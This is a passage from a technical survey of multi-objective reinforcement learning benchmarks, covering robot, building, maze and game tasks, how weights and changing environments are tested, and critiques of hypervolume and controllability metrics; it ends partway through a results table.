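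*Pareto Conditioned Networks* focuses on how many different ratios of the two ores an agent can bring back. The paper's baselines found only a small subset of the possible ratios and used more fuel. Counting ratios is a sensible test for users with non-linear utility, who might need a particular mixture. At fixed prices per unit, though, mixtures other than an even split are of little use, for the same reason that mines 2 and 4 are of little use.

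The environment has also changed. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, MO-Gymnasium's version gives the agent seven numbers by default: the cart's position, speed and direction, and how full it is of each ore. Images are optional. An agent trained on the default version doesn't have to learn to interpret images, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2019. Felten and colleagues also list a version with fixed ore yields, in which the agent doesn't need to watch the bars.

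*[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, returned to images but used offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded trips and never drives during training. The recordings came from several policies, each trained with fixed weights. One set of weights gave fuel no weight and the others gave it little, so the recordings probably contain few trips suited to a high weight on fuel. The study also added 1 to the fuel reward at every step, because the method requires rewards that are never negative. This rewards the cart for every extra step, and because trips in Minecart vary in length, a higher weight on fuel may favor longer trips over ones that use less fuel.

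## Simulated robots: speed against energy

In the multi-objective tasks that use the physics simulator MuJoCo, a simulated robot usually has to move fast while using little energy. The robots are simple bodies with a motor at each joint. Unlike the agents in Fruit Tree and Minecart, a robot controls each motor with a continuous number, so it can often adjust gradually when the weights change.

*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced seven of these tasks and a method for solving them. Later researchers reused both.

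### The robots and their rewards

Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, write out the reward formulas for six of the tasks. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motors. If its forward speed is $v$ and its motor commands are $a_1,\dots,a_6$, it receives at each step

$$r_{\text{speed}}=\min(4,v)+1,\qquad r_{\text{energy}}=5-\sum_k a_k^2$$

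A half-cheetah that stands still gets 1 for speed and 5 for energy. One that runs at a speed of 4, with squared motor commands that add up to 3, gets 5 for speed and 2 for energy. The energy score is based on the size of the motor commands, which is only a rough stand-in for the battery power a real robot would use.

The walker, a pair of legs, has the same two objectives without the cap on speed. The swimmer and the humanoid also trade speed against energy. The ant, a four-legged robot, trades speed along the x-axis against speed along the y-axis, and the energy it uses counts against both. If it can run equally fast in every direction, its best heading changes smoothly with the weights. An ant that ignored the weights and always ran diagonally would still earn about 87% of the best average utility, even without counting its survival bonus.

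The hopper is a single leg that earns rewards for moving forward and for jumping high. Its three-objective version makes energy use a separate objective, so a user can put weight on both jumping high and saving energy.

MO-Gymnasium has the same robots with different rewards. Its half-cheetah has two rewards, one for speed and a control cost that is never positive, and the documentation lists no upper limit on the speed reward. Xu and colleagues' half-cheetah gains no reward for running faster than 4, so an agent trained on one version may learn a top speed that is wrong for the other. Some of the observations also differ. The ant's observation has 27 numbers in Xu and colleagues' version and 105 in the version of MO-Gymnasium that Shianifar and colleagues used.

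The table lists the weights that turn MO-Gymnasium's rewards back into those of the original single-objective tasks, according to Farama Foundation pages including *mo halfcheetah*, *MO-Hopper* and *MO-Swimmer*.

| Robot | Motors | Objectives in MO-Gymnasium | Weights of the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 6 | Speed, energy | 1, 0.1 |
| Walker | 6 | Speed, energy | 1, 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 2 | Speed, energy | 1, 0.0001 |
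| Humanoid | 17 | Speed, energy | 1.25, 0.1 |
| Hopper | 3 | Speed, height, energy | 1, 0, 0.001 |

### A separate policy for each trade-off

Xu and colleagues' method, PGMORL, trains many policies and tries to predict which are worth training further. It starts by training several policies, each on its own fixed weights. Then, in each round, it selects pairs of a policy and a weight vector, trains each policy on its paired weights for a while, and saves any resulting policy that no other policy dominates.

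To choose the pairs, it predicts how much each objective $j$ would improve if a policy trained with weight $\omega_j$ on it:

$$\Delta_j(\omega_j)=A\,\frac{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}-1}{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}+1}+c$$

This is an S-shaped curve. More weight on an objective should bring more improvement, up to a limit. The method fits the four constants $A$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ to past training results from similar policies, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted improvement in a mixture of hypervolume and sparsity.

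Xu and colleagues ran PGMORL six times on each task against five other methods. It had the highest hypervolume on five of the seven tasks and came within 1% of the leader on the other two. On the walker, it reached 4.82 million, compared with 4.44 million for the next best method. The methods differed little on the half-cheetah, where PGMORL reached 5.77 million and a version that chose its pairs at random reached 5.69 million.

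Under the reward formula, the half-cheetah can earn at most 2,500 on each objective over 500 steps. If the reference point is zero, as the figures suggest, no agent can exceed a hypervolume of 6.25 million. Four of the six methods reached at least 90% of that. A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns 500 for speed and 2,500 for energy, which gives a hypervolume of 1.25 million, a fifth of the maximum.

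Xu and colleagues grouped the walker's policies by their network parameters and found four families with different gaits. Within a family, averaging the parameters of neighboring policies gave a working policy in between, usually within 1% of the returns they wanted. This didn't work across families, so the robot has to switch gaits abruptly when the objective weights cross the border between two families.

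They concluded that a single network that adapts to all weights gives up some performance, because a general policy that adapts to new weights with a little extra training reached only 2.10 million on the walker. But Zhu and colleagues later trained one weight-conditioned network to copy PGMORL's policies, and it reached 5.14 million, against 5.21 million for the originals. A single network can therefore represent the different gaits, though it may still have trouble learning them without good examples.

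PGMORL also missed the fast end of the walker's front, which a competing method found. A policy reaches that region only after training for a long time without visible progress, so PGMORL, which uses past improvement to predict where training will help, trains elsewhere.

### What the usual test measures

Researchers usually train an agent once on these robots, run it on a grid of weight vectors, and report hypervolume, sparsity and sometimes expected utility. For example, Zhu and colleagues use 501 equally spaced weight vectors for the two-objective robots, with five runs at each.

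Each episode in such a test starts from rest and uses one weight vector throughout. A robot could therefore get a perfect score even if it fell over whenever its user asked for more speed in mid-stride. This matters because the walker's gaits differ so much, and a robot halfway through a slow step may be in a bad position to start a fast one. Shianifar and colleagues motivate weight-conditioned policies by their use in systems where preferences may change over time, but their test uses the same fixed grid.

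### Relabeling old experience

Shianifar and colleagues tested Hindsight Preference Replay, which adds extra weight vectors to an agent's stored experience. They applied it to CAPQL, a weight-conditioned method that normally trains on each stored step using only the weights the agent had when it took that step.

The procedure adds labels in two ways. After each step with weights $\mathbf{w}$, it draws up to four nearby weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution centered on $\mathbf{w}$ and stores a copy of the step with each. The settings they explored give a typical distance from equal weights of between 0.07 and 0.15. At the end of the episode, it stores every step again with weights based on the episode's total return $\mathbf{G}$:

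$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\propto\operatorname{softplus}(\mathbf{G}),\qquad \operatorname{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$$

The idea is that a run with a high reward on one objective is a good example for a user who cares about that objective. During training, the agent samples from the original and relabeled steps together.

In 2019, Abels and colleagues and Yang and colleagues were already training on one stored step with several weight vectors, which Shianifar and colleagues present as a new direction. The Shianifar method is new mainly in how it chooses the extra weights.

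The table gives the final scores after 300,000 steps, averaged over five seeds. Hypervolume is in millions, and the p-values are for the difference in hypervolume.

| Robot | Utility, CAPQL | Utility, relabeled | Hypervolume, CAPQL | Hypervolume, relabeled | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 | 2,943 | 4.75 | 7.20 | 0.075 |
| Walker | 1,056 | 1,321 | 1.33 | 2.99 | 0.008 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,617 | 1,603 | 8.72 | 5.99 | 0.035 |
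| Humanoid | 323 | 1,613 | 0.52 | 9.63 | 0.0009 |
| Ant | 1,823 | 2,061 | 3.23 | 4.54 | 0.006 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 | 22.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.29 |

The humanoid improved most, with five times the utility. Its sparsity rose from 120 to 487, and because lower sparsity counts as better, the much worse agent scores better on that measure. The gains on the humanoid, walker and ant remain significant after a correction for testing six robots, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008.

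The half-cheetah is the exception, since relabeling lowered its hypervolume by about 31% and left its utility nearly unchanged. Shianifar and colleagues suggest that aggressive relabeling doesn't suit the shape of this task's rewards. They recommend a more cautious version that rejects new labels when they fit the run's return poorly.

The softplus formula may be part of the problem. In MO-Gymnasium, the half-cheetah's energy return is negative, and softplus turns a large negative number into almost zero. If a slow, low-energy run returned 60 for speed and −5 for energy, the formula would put more than 99.9% of the run's new weight on speed, and the agent would learn from it as an example of fast running. The paper's filters wouldn't reject this label, because putting all the weight on speed raises the run's utility. But on the ant, a bonus for staying healthy counts toward every objective,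 according to Farama's *mo ant* page, so both returns can be positive and the formula can work as intended.

However, the half-cheetah's hypervolumes don't fit the documented rewards. The reference point is −100 on both objectives and the energy return can't exceed zero, so the front can extend at most 100 above the reference point on energy. A hypervolume of 8.72 million would require a speed return of about 87,000. An agent that ran that fast would have an average utility of over 40,000, but the reported average is 1,617. The rewards or the reference point in the experiment probably differed from the description. Until someone checks this, the half-cheetah result is weak evidence that relabeling hurts.

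### Weights missing from the training data

A user's priorities can also move outside the range an agent trained on. Zhu and colleagues built D4MORL, an offline learning dataset that can test this. It has 1.8 million recorded runs of five robots, and each run comes with a weight vector. There are six tasks because the hopper has a two-objective version and a three-objective version.

The recordings vary in quality and in the spread of their weights. PGMORL's trained policies produced the expert runs. For the amateur runs, the researchers multiplied the experts' motor commands by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65 on 65% of steps (the swimmer also took some completely random actions). Each quality level has three datasets with different weights:

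- High-H draws weights uniformly over the range that the recorded policies cover.
- Med-H draws weights from the whole range but favors the middle. With two objectives, the paper's formula puts about two thirds of them between 0.25 and 0.75.
- Low-H, by the same kind of formula, draws all its weights from between about 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that trains on it and then faces the full grid has seen no examples for about two thirds of the test weights.

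The agents learn to imitate the recorded motor commands, given the robot's state, the weights and a target return for each objective. When Zhu and colleagues gave the weights to a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) as a separate input, the network tended not to use them, so they attached the weights to each of the other inputs instead.

They tested the narrower datasets on the half-cheetah, with three seeds. The table shows hypervolume in millions for agents that learned from amateur runs.

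| Training weights | Recorded policies | Transformer with weights | Simpler network with weights | Imitation without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-H, whole range | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.77 | 2.92 |
| Med-H, mostly central | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.77 | 3.21 |
| Low-H, central only | 4.21 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.05 |

Training on Med-H, where most weights are central, made no difference. The data still includes some runs for extreme weights, and apparently a few are enough. With Low-H, the two weight-conditioned agents lost 15% and 17% of their hypervolume. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that both still did better than the recorded policies, which suggests that they generalized slightly beyond the data. But they recovered less than half of the hypervolume that the recordings had lost.

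This is the clearest test here of a shift in the weight distribution, since the robot stays the same and only the range of weights changes. (A later benchmark also changes the robots' friction and mass.) But this test uses only one robot, and hypervolume doesn't show which weights the agent handled badly. An agent that gave every user with extreme priorities the nearest policy it knew might score the same as one that responded wrongly to some of them. Zhu and colleagues say that expected utility wasn't applicable because they couldn't collect feedback from users. That reason is strange, because they assume linear utility and already have a grid of weights, which is all the calculation needs.

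Training on a narrow range of weights also looks less harmful on the half-cheetah than it might be elsewhere. The agent in the last column never receives the weights, so it follows the same policy whatever they are. A single policy with a hypervolume of 4.05 million must have an average utility of at least about 2,010, and no agent could average more than 2,500. Ignoring the weights therefore reduces average utility by at most about 20% here.

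The labels on the recordings have a flaw too. For each weight vector, the researchers chose the policy whose returns were closest in proportion to the weights. With equal weights, for instance, this rule picks the policy whose returns are closest to equal, which isn't necessarily the one with the highest utility. If the delivery van's fuel scores are multiplied by ten, the motorway returns (10, 20), the ring road (7, 70) and the back roads (2, 100). At equal weights, the rule picks the motorway, which has the lowest utility of the three. The robots' objectives have more similar scales, so their error is probably much smaller, but an "expert" run may still not be the best one for its label.

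The same rule explains why Zhu and colleagues leave out some weights as unachievable. For the hopper, they exclude putting all the weight on running, because it can't run without leaving the ground. Under linear utility, that weight vector just means maximizing speed, however high the hopper jumps.

Later work on D4MORL doesn't always include the narrow datasets. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares methods on runs with weights drawn uniformly from a wide range, so its improvements in hypervolume don't show whether its agent performs better with weights it wasn't trained on.

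### Why uniform weights have no fixed meaning

All these tests spread their weights evenly, but as with the van's fuel scores, the units of the rewards determine what an even spread means. Return to the half-cheetah that can stand still or run. Running earns it 4 more for speed and 3 less for energy, so it should run once $4w$ exceeds $3(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight on speed. Now multiply the energy reward by 0.1, the factor that the original single-objective task uses. The weights at which the best policy switches are

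$$4w=3(1-w)\;\Rightarrow\; w=\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$
$$4w=0.3(1-w)\;\Rightarrow\; w=\tfrac{0.3}{4.3}\approx 0.07$$

If users' weights are drawn uniformly, running is the better choice for 57% of users on the first scale and 93% on the second. An agent that had only learned to run would therefore look mediocre on the first and nearly perfect on the second.

This affects comparisons between existing versions of the tasks. According to mit-gfx's *PG-MORL*, the code page for Xu and colleagues' tasks, the designers gave the objectives similar scales. For the swimmer, they multiplied the squared motor commands by 0.15. MO-Gymnasium seems to leave the swimmer's squared commands unscaled, as it does for the walker. Farama's single-objective walker multiplies the squared commands by 0.001, and the same factor applied to MO-Gymnasium's energy reward recovers that task. If the swimmer's are also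 unscaled, equal weights in Xu and colleagues' version describe the same trade-off as weights of 0.87 on speed and 0.13 on energy in MO-Gymnasium's. Two papers could therefore both report swimmer results with "uniform weights" but test quite different sets of priorities.

Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 doesn't give the weights a fixed meaning. Zhu and colleagues rescale the returns this way during training, using the lowest and highest values in the recordings, so the scale depends on which runs were recorded. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* sets priorities with a separate parameter for each objective instead of weights, and reports an advantage over weights on complex tasks such as a running humanoid. But users can't tell from those parameters how much speed the robot will lose for each unit of energy it saves.

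A reader needs that exchange rate to compare two tests. A paper can report it by giving the reward formulas along with the weights. The paper can also list the speed and energy use of the best known policy at several points on the grid, which would show how many of the test weights require different behavior.

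## Lunar lander, robots, mazes and buildings: when the environment changes too

A change in the environment can alter the best policy even if the weights stay the same. Suppose roadworks cut the motorway's speed score from 10 to 6. The delivery van's routes now return (6, 2) for the motorway, (2, 10) for the back roads and (7, 7) for the ring road. With a weight of 0.7 on speed, the motorway was the best route, but its utility has fallen from 7.6 to 4.8. The van should now take the ring road, which has a utility of 7.

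In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulated offices. They gave comfort a weight of 1 and trained agents with energy weights from 0 to 5. To make the weights comparable, they divided energy use by what a standard controller consumes in the same type of building and climate. Even so, at high energy weights the agent in the small office turned the heating and cooling off, while temperatures in the medium office barely shifted.

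An agent tested with new weights in a new environment can fail to adapt to either the weights or the environment, and a single score may not show which.

### A family of decision problems

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define a multi-objective contextual Markov decision process. It is a family of MOMDPs, one for each context $c$, where a context is a set of numbers that describes the environment, such as its gravity or friction:

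$$c\;\mapsto\;\big(S,\;A,\;P_c,\;\mathbf{r}_c,\;\mu_c,\;\gamma\big)$$

All members of the family share the states $S$, the actions $A$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The transition probabilities $P_c$, the rewards $\mathbf{r}_c$ and the starting distribution $\mu_c$ depend on the context, which stays constant during an episode. Under linear utility, the agent's task is to find, for each weight vector, the policy with the highest average utility across contexts:

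$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi}_{c}\big]$$

How well an agent can do depends on whether it can tell which context it is in. Suppose the motorway has roadworks on half of all days and the weight on speed is 0.7. A van that can detect the roadworks can take the motorway on clear days and the ring road on the others. Without that information, it should always take the ring road, because the motorway averages only 6.2. It then scores 0.6 less than it could on every clear day, however much it is trained.

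For this reason, Teoh and colleagues want an agent's observations to give it enough information to act optimally in every context. Their robots sense the position and speed of their joints but not the friction of the floor, so the agent also receives its last two states and actions. That seems a short record for working out, say, the mass of every part of a humanoid's body, so some of the losses below may come from missing information.

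### The MORL-Generalization benchmark

The benchmark has six domains. Four adapt the lunar lander and robots from MO-Gymnasium, which earlier tests used without changes. The fifth uses Super Mario Bros., and the sixth, a lava maze, is new.

| Domain | Objectives | What varies | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Landing, stability, fuel for main and side engines | Gravity, wind, turbulence, engine power, starting position | 8 |
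| Hopper | Speed, height, energy | Body masses, joint damping, friction | 6 |
| Half-cheetah | Speed, energy | Body masses, friction | 5 |
| Humanoid | Speed, energy | Body masses, joint damping | 5 |
| Super Mario | Moving forward, coins, game score | Stage of the game | 8 |
| Lava maze | Avoiding lava, time | Layout, starting position, value of each of three goals | 8 |

Teoh and colleagues tested eight algorithms with five random seeds each, though no domain suited all eight. They tested seven on the hopper and three on Super Mario. During training, the environment changed at random after every episode. In testing, each agent ran for 100 episodes at a time (32 in Super Mario), and agents that take linear weights received a new weight vector, drawn uniformly, for each episode.

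Where possible, the test environments came from the edges of the training range. In the hardest hopper setting, for example, friction is a tenth of its normal value, the thigh is more than twice its normal weight, and the torso weighs almost nothing. The scores therefore reflect performance in extreme conditions better than in ordinary ones.

### The normalized hypervolume ratio

Some environments allow higher returns than others, so raw hypervolumes aren't comparable between them. Teoh and colleagues first rescale the returns in each context:

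$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}=\frac{\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}^{\min}_c}{\mathbf{v}^{\max}_c-\mathbf{v}^{\min}_c}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^{\min}_c$ and $\mathbf{v}^{\max}_c$ hold the lowest and highest value of each objective on the best front for that context, $F^*_c$. The normalized hypervolume generalization ratio compares the agent's rescaled front $\tilde F_c$ with the rescaled best front $\tilde F_c^*$:

$$\mathrm{NHGR}=\frac{\mathrm{HV}(\tilde F_c;\mathbf{0})}{\mathrm{HV}(\tilde F^*_c;\mathbf{0})}$$

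A perfect agent scores 1. When the best front for an environment is unknown, Teoh and colleagues estimate it from specialists, which are agents trained only in that environment. The agent under test is a generalist, meaning it trains across many environments.

The van example shows a serious flaw in the ratio. On clear roads, both objectives range from 2 to 10 on the front, so rescaling puts the motorway at (1, 0), the back roads at (0, 1) and the ring road at (5/8, 5/8). The boxes for the motorway and the back roads have no area, so the ring road supplies the entire hypervolume. A van that always takes the ring road, whatever its weights, therefore has a ratio of 1, while a van that switches correctly between the motorway and the back roads but never uses the ring road has a ratio of 0, although its average utility is 8 out of a possible 8.125.

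Because of the reference point, a solution with the front's lowest value on any objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. With two objectives, as in the half-cheetah, humanoid and maze domains, the hypervolume therefore leaves out the best solutions for users who put all their weight on one objective.

Teoh and colleagues also report the agent's expected utility divided by that of the best front. The table gives both this ratio and the hypervolume ratio for the agent with the best hypervolume ratio in each domain. The hypervolume figures average only the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of unusual runs, while the utility figures are ordinary averages.

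| Domain | Best agent | Hypervolume ratio | Expected utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | MORL/D SB | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Lava maze | MORL/D SB | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Super Mario | GPI-LS | 0.07 | 0.47 |

(The two MORL/D methods train a population of policies, and the PSA version also adjusts their weights during training.)

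All six domains leave a lot of room for improvement, but how much depends on the measure. In Super Mario, an agent that does very poorly on hypervolume still gets almost half the utility of the best front. The utility ratio makes little sense in the maze, because even the best agent's average utility was negative there. The scoring seems to count negative results as zero.

### What the generalists lost

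On the half-cheetah, GPI-LS had a ratio of 0.10 in the hardest setting, 0.14 on a slippery floor and 0.26 with the ordinary robot on the ordinary floor, so it was far below the specialists even under ordinary conditions. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common drawback of training on randomized environments, which often produces agents that transfer well but do worse than they could in each individual environment.

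Teoh and colleagues suggest a reason specific to multiple objectives. Several algorithms keep an archive of their best policies and discard any that another policy dominates. If one route returned (5, 5) in a storm and another returned (7, 7) on a clear day, the algorithm would discard the storm route, even if nothing better were possible in a storm. The archive gradually fills with policies for easy conditions.

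In a maze called Room, the specialist consistently took the best routes under three weightings of lava and time, while the generalist wandered at random around the three goals. The generalist probably scored above zero only because it reached them by chance. But the specialist was GPI-LS and the generalist was MORL/D SB, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the training. A better comparison is between GPI-LS as a specialist and GPI-LS as a generalist. As a generalist, it averaged only 0.02 across the mazes, which suggests that training on many layouts was the problem.

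In Super Mario, Teoh and colleagues kept stage 3-3 out of training. It looks like a mixture of three other stages, so an agent that had learned general skills should have coped with it. The agents' scores on it were negligible, and the paper concludes that they had memorized the other stages. This may be right, but the best agent scored only 0.07 across all the test stages, and an agent that had learned very little would also fail on stage 3-3.

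The agents also had only 31 stages to learn from. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on growing sets of generated Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 levels they had never seen. More training levels generally improved the results, so some of the failure on stage 3-3 may come from a lack of variety. (Neither test isolates changing weights.)

### The same goal on different floors

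Teoh and colleagues also scored the hopper with one fixed formula, close to the reward of the original single-objective task. The formula rewards speed and staying upright, gives energy a tiny weight, and ignores height. They tried many solutions from each multi-objective agent on each floor and kept the best result.

On the ordinary floor, the best input to one MORL/D agent put more weight on speed, and the hopper leaned forward. On a slippery floor, the best input balanced speed with height, which kept the hopper upright. In the hardest setting, the best input emphasized height and saving energy. Several multi-objective agents beat SAC, a single-objective method trained directly on the formula, even though SAC had as many attempts.

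Teoh and colleagues see this as an argument for vector rewards, because the agent has a range of behaviors to fall back on. It is less encouraging for a user who wants to set the weights once. If the agent had the optimal policy for every weight vector on every floor, the weights in the formula should have worked best everywhere. Instead, someone had to search for a new input on each floor to pursue the same goal.

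### Buildings with different walls and climates

Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025), in *BEAVER*, apply the same framework to heating and cooling. The agent controls the temperature in each zone of a simulated commercial building and has two objectives, comfort and low energy cost. The temperature $T_i$ of zone $i$ follows

$$C_i\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_{j}\frac{T_j-T_i}{R_{ij}}+Q_i$$

where $C_i$ is the heat the zone can store per degree, $R_{ij}$ is the resistance of the wall between zones $i$ and $j$, and $Q_i$ is the heat from equipment, people and sunlight. For an outside wall, $T_j$ is the outdoor temperature. Better insulation raises $R$, while a different climate changes the weather outside. The agent never learns which walls or climate it has.

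Liu and colleagues compared agents trained on one building with agents trained on a mixture, using five sets of wall properties and five runs. The table shows hypervolume in tens of millions.

| Training | Walls 1 | Walls 2 | Walls 3 | Walls 4 | Walls 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 9.35 | 9.38 | 8.49 | 9.76 | 9.27 |
| Mixture | 9.38 | 9.37 | 8.59 | 9.67 | 9.32 |

Training on a mixture made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop on the third set of walls to a failure to generalize, but this building may also be harder to keep comfortable at low cost. They have no specialist agent for that building, so the best possible score is unknown.

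The climate test has the same problem, because a cool climate needs more heating and even a perfect agent might lose utility there. The agent trained in a warm marine climate, where its hypervolume was 10.13. Its hypervolume was 10.00 in a hot humid climate and 9.59 in a warm dry one, but between 8.59 and 8.78 in the other three. Percentage drops are also misleading, because both rewards include a fixed bonus at every step. A fall in expected utility from 9,670 to 8,710 is only about 10%, but the part of the utility that the agent could influence may have fallen much further.

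Taboga and colleagues trained specialists, one for each of 100 test houses, with the weight on energy set to zero. The specialists clearly beat a generalist that had trained on many other houses. Giving the generalist a few facts about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction, closed part of the gap. Both generalists, with and without these facts, did reasonably well in most houses but failed badly in a few.

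### An earlier test in worlds that kept changing

Researchers had combined changing weights with changing surroundings before these benchmarks existed. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, used three small grid worlds with two objectives each: Deep Sea Treasure, Resource Gathering, and a search for victims among fires. The agents faced nine weight vectors in turn, for 800 episodes each, over 30 runs. The objects stayed in place during a run in one experiment, while in the other a quarter of them moved every 100 episodes.

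Like Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent, theirs stores policies. When the weights move by more than a set distance, it starts from the stored policy whose weights are closest to the new ones and continues learning. Abdelfattah and colleagues compared it with two methods that learn a set of policies in advance, and with an agent that starts from scratch after each change.

With fixed objects, the sets of policies learned in advance did best and the new agent came close. Once objects moved, the new agent did significantly better than all three alternatives, and the sets learned in advance sometimes did worse than starting from scratch, because they were optimal for the old map. This shows a risk of freezing policies, but the comparison wasn't fair, since only some of the agents could keep learning.

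The weights also mattered less in this test than one would expect from nine weight vectors. Assuming the original treasure values and no discounting, eight of them favored the most valuable treasure wherever it lay on the grid.

Their measure of loss is also flawed, because it subtracts the average reward just after a change from the average just before it, even though the two are calculated with different weights. If the weight on speed fell from 1 to 0.5, a van that switched to the ring road immediately would still show a loss of 3, because the best possible utility is lower at the new weights.

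### Separating the two failures

The results above don't show whether agents fail because they can't follow new weights or because their surroundings change. In MORL-Generalization, comparing the agent with specialists removes some of the ambiguity, because the specialists face the same range of weights. But a generalist could score 0.3 because it walks badly under all weights, or because it has one good gait and uses it whatever the weights are. Hypervolume doesn't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure whether the agent follows its weights.

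A clearer test would change the weights and the environment separately and then together, and measure regret each time. Suppose two vans start on clear roads with a weight of 0.2 on speed, so both take the back roads. One van adapts only to new weights, and the other only to roadworks. The table shows their regret when the weight on speed rises to 0.9, when roadworks start on the motorway, and when both happen.

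| | Van that follows only the weights | Van that notices only roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| Weights change | 0 | 6.4 |
| Roadworks start | 0 | 0 |
| Both change | 1.4 | 4.2 |

A benchmark that reported only the last row would show that two vans had losses, but not that the causes were different. Testing each change separately shows that one van ignores its weights. The combined test is also necessary because the van that follows its weights passes both separate tests and fails only when the changes come together. This van passes the roadworks test only because someone with a weight of 0.2 on speed doesn't use the motorway. At a weight of 0.7, it would have lost 2.2, so researchers should repeat the comparison from several starting weights.

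The studies fill different parts of this comparison.

| Study | Neither changes | Only weights change | Only environment changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | No | Specialists only | Fixed formula only | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, in the training climate | No | Yes |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taboga and colleagues | Specialists only | Tasks defined, but no single agent adapted | Yes | No |
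| *PROMO* | Balanced weights only | Yes | No | No |

*PROMO* (2026) tests a single policy for a four-legged robot. Over 100 weight vectors in simulation, the correlation between weights and matching objectives was 0.84, and the robot fell in 7.5% of runs on average. On the real robot, changing the weights cut energy use by up to 30% and position error by up to 39% compared with balanced weights, but each setting had only five trials. The paper explicitly leaves out changes in the robot's surroundings, so it doesn't show whether the robot's behavior would still match the weights on a different surface, such as ice.

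None of these studies ran one agent through all four conditions. BEAVER could cover them with modest additions, since it already includes an agent's results in its training climate and in five others. Researchers would need to run that agent at individual fixed weight vectors as well as across the whole range, record its utility at each, and train a specialist in each climate to estimate the best achievable utility.

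## Tetris, Snake and a team battle game: does the agent follow the weights?

A network that receives the weights as an input can still learn to ignore them. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that single-policy agents often settle on a safe average behavior and keep to it when the weights shift. During training, they penalize the policy unless its actions for two nearby weight vectors differ in proportion to the distance between the vectors. The penalty pushes the agent to respond to its weights, but not necessarily in the right direction. It also pushes the agent to change its behavior inside a weight region, where the best policy stays the same.

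In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can distinguish an agent that follows its weights from one that never receives them.

### Three games and three agents

They built PufferMO, a multi-objective version of PufferLib, a library designed for fast training. An agent completes 150 million steps of the battle game in about four minutes and 3 billion steps of Tetris in about 17. (Shianifar and colleagues trained their robots for 300,000 steps.) This speed made it practical to train 30 agents with each algorithm in each game.

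| Game | Setting | Objectives and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base | Dying −1, experience 0.00169, destroying a tower 4.53 |
| Snake | 256 snakes compete for food on one grid | Food 0.1, remains of other snakes 0.01, collision −1 |
| Tetris | One player | Clearing several lines up to 1, dropping a piece quickly 0.02, rotating a piece 0.01 |

(MOBA stands for multiplayer online battle arena, the genre of Dota 2.)

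The first agent uses PPO, a popular single-objective algorithm, and trains on the ordinary sum of the rewards. The second uses MOPPO, a version of PPO that takes the weights as an input and estimates a separate value for each objective. The third is MOPPO without the weight input, so it trains under changing weights but learns one policy that does well on average.

### Rank correlation, one objective at a time

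De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability for objective $d$ as an average over weight vectors:

$$\mathrm{CO}^d=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[f^d(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})\big]$$

The function $f^d$ scores how well the agent's returns match the weights it was given. They leave the choice of function open and recommend rank correlation. Let $W^d$ be the weights on objective $d$ in all the test vectors and $V^d$ the returns that the agent obtained on that objective. Spearman's correlation replaces each list with its ranks $R$, from lowest to highest, and takes the ordinary correlation of the two:

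$$\rho^d=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(R(W^d),R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\,\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return, −1 means it always brought a lower one, and 0 means no relation.

Earlier work on control by weights, such as *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the weight vector and the return vector. This score is lenient because any two vectors of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction. An agent with equal returns on three objectives scores at least 0.58, even when the user puts all the weight on one.

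### The results

Each agent played under 30 equally spaced weight vectors. Correlations marked with an asterisk are significant at the 0.001 level.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.3302 | 2.307 | 0.788 | |
| MOBA | MOPPO, no weights | 0.3447 | 1.648 | 0.764 | |
| MOBA | MOPPO with weights | 0.3651 | 1.690 | 0.848 | Survival 0.520\*, experience 0.737\*, towers 0.056 |
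| Snake | PPO | 1.1680 | 1.990 | 0.783 | |
| Snake | MOPPO, no weights | 0.3098 | 1.762 | 0.760 | |
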